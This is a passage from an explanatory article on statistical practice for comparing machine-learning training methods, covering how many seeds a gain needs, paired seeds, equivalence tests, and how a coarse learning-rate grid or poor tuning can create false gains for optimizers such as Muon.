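Fischetti states that his grid, in which neighboring learning rates differ by a factor of 2.99, can't detect a shift in the best rate smaller than a factor of 3. If reusing each batch for four steps only imitated a higher learning rate, the best rate with reuse should be about a quarter of the baseline's, slightly more than one grid step lower. At a batch size of 32, the best rate tested with reuse was one grid step above the baseline's in the first sweep and one step below it in a later replication.

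His eight seeds are much more informative about noise. He included a control that was statistically identical to the baseline, so any difference between them was noise. The control took 0.98 to 1.00 times as many steps as the baseline to reach the target loss, and the ratio varied by 3–6% between seeds. Because the control shares the baseline's best learning rate and grid, it measures only seed noise.

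The search is good enough to support his largest result, that reuse needed 3.9 times as many steps as the baseline at a batch size of 32. There, moving the baseline one grid step above its best learning rate raised its loss by only 0.03 nats in the first sweep. At a batch size of 512, the comparison is too close to settle with this grid and these seeds. The same move raised the loss by 0.27 nats, so missing the best rate by half a grid step would raise it by about 0.07 nats if the loss curve is a parabola. Reuse needed 42% more steps than the baseline to reach the original target, but about the same number to reach a lower one.

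*Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tests SOMA, a version of Muon that measures each gradient at slightly shifted weights. On a small artificial problem, the paper tunes the learning rate for Muon and reuses it for SOMA. It then tries ten shift sizes for SOMA, a setting Muon doesn't have. SOMA's best results are 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points better than Muon's on 512 held-out examples, or about 5 to 12 examples.

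This design has two opposing biases. SOMA had ten chances to score well and Muon had one, so selection bias favours SOMA, although the researchers reduced it by taking the median of eight seeds. They also chose the learning rate for Muon, so SOMA might have done better at another rate. The size of each bias is unknown, so the gain could be too large or too small.

Their language-model experiments continued training from published weights, with three seeds per optimizer. On a model with 124 million weights, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 22.96 for Muon, 22.95 for SOMA and 23.12 for AdamW, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Muon and SOMA differ by one standard deviation, which supports the researchers' claim that SOMA matches Muon but would not support a claim that it is better. On a model with 70 million weights, Muon had a perplexity of 33.60 and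 SOMA 33.66. This gap is six standard deviations but only 0.0018 nats, which a grid factor of 2 could produce even at the lower curvature.

Muon's lead over AdamW on the larger model is about 0.007 nats. At a curvature of 0.02, a grid factor of 4 can create a gap that large, but a factor of 2 can't. The standard deviation between seeds is only about 0.0004 nats, probably because every run started from the same pretrained weights. With so little seed noise, the break-even grid factor in the worked model is about 1.7, so seeds would be the larger source of error only on a grid almost as fine as √2.

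## How to judge whether a reported gain is real

A reported gain can come from a better method, a lucky seed, or a search that favored one method over the other. Repeated runs and a statistical test can rule out a lucky seed, but they can't rule out a search that favored one method, as in the worked model.

### How many seeds a gain needs

Suppose each method gets n runs that differ only in the seed, and the standard deviation between seeds is σ. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two methods' averages has variance 2σ²/n.

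A researcher also has to choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when the methods are equally good, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ, usually 80%. On a bell curve, these choices correspond to z values of 1.96 and 0.84. To meet both, Δ must be at least 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) standard deviations of the difference, which gives:

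n = 2σ²(z for significance + z for power)²/Δ²

With the usual choices, n is about 15.7σ²/Δ². Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the formula to language models trained by reinforcement learning, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 (5 percentage points) between seeds:

| Gain to detect | Seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
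| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many seeds. A 2-point gain measured with one or three seeds is therefore very weak evidence on a task this noisy.

The σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation between independent runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test set, instead. The estimate of σ also has to come from a similar task, because σ differs a lot between set-ups. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three image classifiers on three datasets with 50 seeds each, and found standard deviations from 0.13 to 0.69 points. Detecting a gain of half a point takes 2 seeds per method with the smallest of these and 30 with the largest. σ also varies between language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports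 a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the loss for a model with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of text, three times the OpenEuroLLM figure. Detecting a gain of 0.01 nats takes 11 seeds with the larger figure and 2 with the smaller.

Researchers who don't know σ can estimate it with a pilot, for which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds. Ten runs give σ only to within about 24%, so the calculated number of seeds can easily be off by half. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that using an upper confidence limit for the pilot's variance instead of the estimate made studies much less likely to be too small.

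The formula also underestimates the detectable gain when n is very small, because it treats σ as known. For three seeds per method it gives 2.3σ, but a t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in σ, needs about 3σ. Detecting differences in yes-or-no outcomes takes far more runs. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two networks on a reinforcement-learning task, detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that learn the task would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference would take 369.

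Reducing σ is sometimes easier than adding seeds. Verma found that runs using a 4-bit number format had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. A result obtained this way applies to 4-bit training and may not hold elsewhere. Huang tried to remove noise after training by adjusting each final score for the run's early validation loss. With 50 runs per model, this narrowed the confidence intervals by 2–9% in eight of nine comparisons, but with ten runs per model it widened all nine.

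### The probability of outperforming

With enough seeds, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend estimating P(A>B), the probability that a run of method A beats a run of method B when the seeds and data splits vary. It is 0.5 for equally good methods. They suggest 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful gain, because it separated noise from published improvements reasonably well on their five tasks. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, 0.75 corresponds to an average lead of 0.95σ.

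The test works as follows:

1. Train both methods 29 times, in pairs that share a data split and seeds.
2. Calculate the share of pairs that A wins.
3. Draw 29 pairs at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the share. Do this many times, and take the middle 95% of the shares as a confidence interval. This is the bootstrap.
4. Conclude that A is better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

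The number 29 comes from a formula for comparing two sets of ranked results:

N = ((1.645 + 1.645)/(√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)))² = 28.9

The two values of 1.645 set the false positive and false negative rates at 5% each. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.6 would raise the required number of pairs to 181.

A has to win at least 20 of the 29 pairs to pass. With 20 wins the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.86, and with 19 its lower end drops to 0.48, below 0.5. A can therefore pass with 69% of the pairs, less than the 75% threshold, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 0.75.

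Bouthillier and colleagues used the variances they had measured to simulate how often different decision rules give the wrong answer. Under two of the rules, method A counts as better when its lead exceeds 2σ, the average size of published improvements.

| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, lead above 2σ | About 10% | About 75% |
| Average of 50 runs each, lead above 2σ | Below 5% | About 90% |
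| P(A>B) test, 50 runs each | About 5% | About 30% |

A rough calculation reproduces the first row. In the usual comparison of single runs, a method with no advantage leads by more than 2σ about 8% of the time. A method with a moderate true lead of 0.95σ passes the same threshold only 23% of the time, so the comparison misses it 77% of the time. Averaging 50 runs removes most of the noise, but with the threshold still at 2σ, the comparison misses nearly every real gain smaller than that.

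### Paired seeds

Two runs, one of each method, form a pair if they share a seed and therefore, where the code allows it, the same data order and initial weights. If an easy data split raises both scores, subtracting one from the other cancels the effect. If r is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds, pairing multiplies both the variance of the difference and the number of seeds needed by 1 − r. In the 5-point example above, r = 0.5 would reduce the number of seeds needed from 16 to 8.

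Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations from 0.68 to 0.99 between paired runs. Most were above 0.9, which would reduce the number of seeds needed by a factor of ten or more. But these results came from a simulated economy, in which both versions of a policy apparently settled into similar tax regimes when they shared a seed. Pairing seeds may help much less with neural networks. Two different architectures can't share initial weights, and Melis, Dyer and Blunsom found that language models trained twice with the same seed differed almost as much as models trained with different seeds.

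With only three seeds, pairing makes a real gain harder to detect if r, the correlation between paired runs, is close to zero. A paired t-test on three differences requires the average difference to exceed 4.30 standard errors, compared with 2.78 for an unpaired test on the same six runs. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, since it should do no harm, and that is nearly true with many seeds.

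### What three seeds can establish

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a strict protocol for small gains. The researcher trains both methods with each seed, records the difference, and calculates a bootstrap interval for the average difference. The researcher then runs a sign-flip test, which relies on the fact that if the methods were equal, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test reverses the signs at random many times, and its p-value is the fraction of these trials in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The researcher may claim a gain only if the whole interval is above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

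Du applied the protocol to small changes in training recipes, with three seeds each. These included label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, and word dropout, which hides 10% of the words.

| Task and change | Average gain (points) | 95% interval | p, sign-flip test | p, unpaired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), label smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
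| News articles, label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| News articles, both changes | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

The protocol rejected all three gains, but with three seeds it would have rejected any gain. Three differences have eight possible sign patterns. If all three differences are positive, the observed pattern and its mirror image are the two most extreme, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/8, or 0.25. (The 0.24 values arise because the test samples the patterns at random.) The lowest possible p-value is 0.125 with four seeds, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but it can't accept any gain with fewer than six.

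With only three seeds, a bootstrap interval on its own gives too many false positives. If all three differences are positive, every resampled average is positive too, so the interval must lie above zero. When the methods are equal, this happens by luck one time in eight, so the false-positive rate is at least 12.5%.

With only three seeds, a t-test still has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of three standard deviations across seeds. That is less than half a point for the least variable of Huang's classifiers but 15 points for Verma's language models. The three-seed pilot in *Memory or a Clock?* could have supported only a gap of about 20 points or more.

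Three seeds are equally poor evidence that two methods perform the same. In *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), for example, the three seeds can rule out a large effect, but not a small one. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a test with five seeds per method found no significant difference on the noisiest task, but the same test with fifteen seeds found a significant difference between the new method and every baseline. In the paper's simulation, when the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times as bad as the new method's, five seeds were enough to detect the difference 33% of the time, ten seeds 69% and fifteen 84%.

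A claim that a new method matches the baseline needs an equivalence test. In advance, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an experiment in which two methods, with two runs each, scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. With a margin of 0.01, an experiment of that size would show equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were identical, it would take twelve runs per method to raise that to 80%.

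### Why a test on seeds is not enough

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) gives a clear example of a gain that would have held up across seeds but mostly disappeared after tuning. It tests a change to the Muon optimizer that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. Xin first ran both versions at one shared setting, on a model with 1.9 million active parameters. The new version's loss was lower by 0.035 bits per byte, and the noise between seeds was about 0.001. A gain 35 times the noise would pass any test across seeds, given enough seeds to run the test.

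Xin then tuned the learning rate and its product with the weight decay separately for each version. The shared setting was too high for both. The best product was about a quarter of the shared value for the new version and a fifth for the standard one, so the shared setting had hurt the standard version more. With each version at its own best setting, the new version's lead shrank by about 90%, to 0.0026, and its compute saving fell from 1.52 times to 1.03 times.

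The remaining lead is probably real, since the new version won on all four paired seeds and the 95% interval runs from 0.0018 to 0.0034. Du's protocol would still reject it, because four seeds can't produce a p-value below 0.125. A test on seeds is much more likely to accept the large false gain than the small real one.

A coarse grid can produce a false gain, just as a single shared setting can. In the worked model's example, the curvature is 0.02 and the seed standard deviation is 0.005 nats. If two equally good methods are each tuned on a grid of learning rates spaced tenfold apart, then run with ten seeds at the chosen rate, their difference is significant at the 5% level about two times in three. With 100 seeds it is significant almost nine times in ten, because the extra seeds make the test more sensitive to the grid error. With twofold spacing and ten seeds, the false positive rate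 is close to the intended 5%.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps deal with both sources of error.

1. Before training, decide on the smallest gain that would matter, the hyperparameters to tune and the number of runs. Give both methods the same number, including any runs spent developing the new one.
2. Sweep the learning rate coarsely for each method separately. If the best rate is at the end of the grid, extend the grid until it isn't.
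3. Add learning rates around each method's best point.
4. Retrain each method at its best rate, or its best two, with seeds that played no part in the search.
5. Plot the loss against the learning rate for both methods on one chart, including the runs that failed.
6. Compare the fresh runs with a test that suits the number of seeds.

A fair tuning budget is harder to choose when the new method has an extra hyperparameter. The same number of runs covers its settings less thoroughly, which puts it at a disadvantage, but extra runs give it more chances to get a good result by luck. The best compromise is probably to tune the shared hyperparameters equally for both methods and report separately what the extra one added.

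*Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) describes a search similar to steps 2 and 3. For AdamW, the coarse sweep ran from 0.1 down to 0.00001 in tenfold steps. The researchers then tried about ten rates per optimizer near the best coarse value, and stopped when the chosen rate beat both its neighbours. This rule ensures that the best rate is inside the grid, but doesn't ensure the grid is fine enough, because the middle of three widely spaced points can beat its neighbours too.

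Researchers can choose the grid spacing based on the size of the gain they want to claim. In the worked model, the largest grid error is ch²/8, where c is the curvature and h is the spacing in doublings of the learning rate. To keep this error to at most a quarter of a gain Δ, h must be no more than √(2Δ/c). For a gain of 0.01 nats, the grid factor can be at most 2 when c is 0.02, about 1.5 when c is 0.06, and about 1.3 when c is 0.14. Researchers can estimate c from the coarse sweep.

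Fresh seeds matter because a search can select a configuration that works well only on the seeds it used. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) shows this problem in automatic tuning tools by testing the chosen settings on 1,000 seeds not used in tuning. Tuning with 10 or 100 seeds per evaluation was slower than tuning with one, but the settings generalized better to the new seeds. The paper recommends varying seeds both during and after the search.

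The chart in step 5 requires no extra training, and it lets readers check most of the other steps. They can see whether each optimum is inside the grid and how steeply the loss rises on each side. They can also cover some points to see whether a coarser search would have changed the winner, as with PiSSA and SparseLoRA. If the new method's curve is lower everywhere, the gain doesn't depend on the grid. If both curves reach the same minimum loss at different rates, the gain comes entirely from the choice of rate.

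### Dividing 30 runs

Suppose a researcher can run each method 30 times. They could try three learning rates with ten seeds each, or ten rates with three seeds each. The better choice depends on how much they already know about the best rate.

If researchers know only that the best learning rate lies somewhere in a hundredfold range, three evenly spaced rates covering that range are a factor of 10 apart, and ten are a factor of 1.67 apart. The next table gives the standard deviation of the measured difference between two equally good methods, again using the worked model's example values. It also includes a two-stage search, with one seed at each of ten rates and then ten new seeds at each of the best two.

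| Division of 30 runs | From the grid | From the seeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rates × 10 seeds | 0.0116 | 0.0022 | 0.012 |
| 10 rates × 3 seeds | 0.0006 | 0.0041 | 0.004 |
| 10 rates × 1 seed, then best 2 × 10 | 0.0006 | 0.0022 | About 0.003 |

Testing ten learning rates with three seeds each gives about a third of the error of testing three rates with ten seeds each. The two-stage search does slightly better. Its total error includes an allowance for the first stage, which sometimes misses the best rate because it runs only one seed per rate.

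The ten-rate design also allows fitting a parabola to the 15 runs at the five learning rates nearest the best one. The fit estimates the lowest loss about as precisely as six runs at a single rate would, and it removes most of the grid error. It is reliable only if the loss is close to a parabola over those five rates, which span a factor of about 8.

Three learning rates with ten seeds each are the better choice if an earlier sweep has already narrowed the range to a factor of 4. The rates are then only a factor of 2 apart, and the total error is 0.0025, compared with 0.0041 for ten rates with three seeds each. Three rates with ten seeds are also better over the hundredfold range when training is very noisy, with a seed standard deviation above about 1.7 times the performance lost by missing the best rate by a factor of 2. Some reinforcement-learning tasks may be that noisy, and so may comparisons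 among the top quarter of settings in the JumpStart study, where seeds and settings mattered about equally.

### When only one run is affordable

One objection is that nobody can follow this procedure for a large language model, because a single run may take weeks on thousands of chips. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* notes that two recent comparisons with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters used one run per method. *SPICE* (2026), which proposes a way to train a model on machines that exchange only part of their weights, used one seed per configuration and used the available compute for tuning instead.

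That choice is reasonable, because the wrong learning rate can easily hurt a baseline more than an unlucky seed, but it leaves seed noise in the results. To estimate that noise, the researchers cite a similar study of 134-million-parameter models, which found standard deviations of up to 0.011 over four seeds, and they round their losses to two decimal places. If σ were 0.011, single runs of two equally good methods would differ by more than 0.03 about one time in twenty, so many of the differences that remain after rounding to 0.01 would still be noise.

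Some researchers could also do more training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed only one additional run to complete their three-seed check on a 35-billion-parameter model, and they advise doing this check before the comparisons. The advice is harder to follow for pretraining, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning.

A check that takes less compute is to repeat only the end of a run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and completed the last 10% three times on different data. The three versions' average scores over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This check takes 20% more compute than one run, but it probably understates the noise, because all three versions share their initial weights and the first 90% of training.

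Instead of tuning a large model directly, researchers usually run small-scale sweeps and extrapolate the best learning rate. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that the best rate follows a power law in the size of the model and the amount of text. They trained models with 22 to 707 million parameters and found that the best rates at large scale were higher than the law predicted. In one test, they predicted the best rate for the largest model on 100 billion tokens from much shorter sweeps, which took 13% as much compute as a full-length sweep. The predicted rate was too low and raised the loss by 0.0066 nats, which would have taken 17% more compute to make up. With longer sweeps, which took 55% as much compute as the full-length one, the extra compute needed fell to 1.5%.

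An error of 0.0066 nats on the baseline alone could create a false gain as large as some of Muon's reported leads at 1.2 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues reduced the 17% penalty to 1.2% by extrapolating the effective learning rate, which measures how much each step changes the direction of the weights, instead of the learning rate itself.

Other shortcuts depend on similar assumptions. A popular method called μP rescales the learning rate so that one value suits networks of different widths. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training, and that afterwards weight decay is mainly what lets the learning rate transfer between widths. A small sweep that uses a different weight decay from the large run could therefore give the wrong learning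 rate. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) extrapolates from narrow models to wide ones and from short runs to long ones, because sweeps over trillions of tokens take too much compute even with a small model.

The second extrapolation is of the gain itself, which may change with scale. In Xin's study, the new version's lead in loss after tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 as the model grew eightfold, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon's lead over AdamW shrank with size. Xin's larger models had only one seed each, and some of their best settings fell outside the range tried, so the growth is uncertain. Xin also predicted the best settings for the largest model from the two smaller ones. The predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, which raised the loss by 0.0014 for the standard version and 0.0020 for the new one. Most of this error cancels in the comparison because both predictions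 were too high, but the lead would have been wrong by 27–39% if only one version had used a predicted setting.

A single run can still support a claim if the gain is large enough. As a rough rule, the lead should exceed 2.8σ + ch²/8. The first term is two standard deviations of the difference between single runs, and the second is the baseline's largest possible grid error. The new method's own grid error can only make its lead look smaller. For the models that Wen and colleagues trained, with a twofold grid, a curvature of 0.03 and the OpenEuroLLM value of σ, the threshold is 0.011 nats. Muon's leads at 130 million parameters, 0.022 to 0.065, are well above this, but three of its four leads at 1.2 billion are below 0.010. The rule assumes that the baseline's best learning rate is inside its grid, and that a σ measured on small models applies to larger ones.

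Researchers who can't meet such a threshold can still report what their runs rule out. In the orthogonality study, one variant of the constraint did better than the simpler version on some seeds and worse on others. The researchers reported that their intervals ruled out an improvement larger than 0.0049 nats at one training length and 0.0003 at another, rather than calling the two versions equal. The equivalent for a single run would be to report the learning rates tried for each method, whether each optimum was inside the grid, and the lead alongside the best available estimate of σ.
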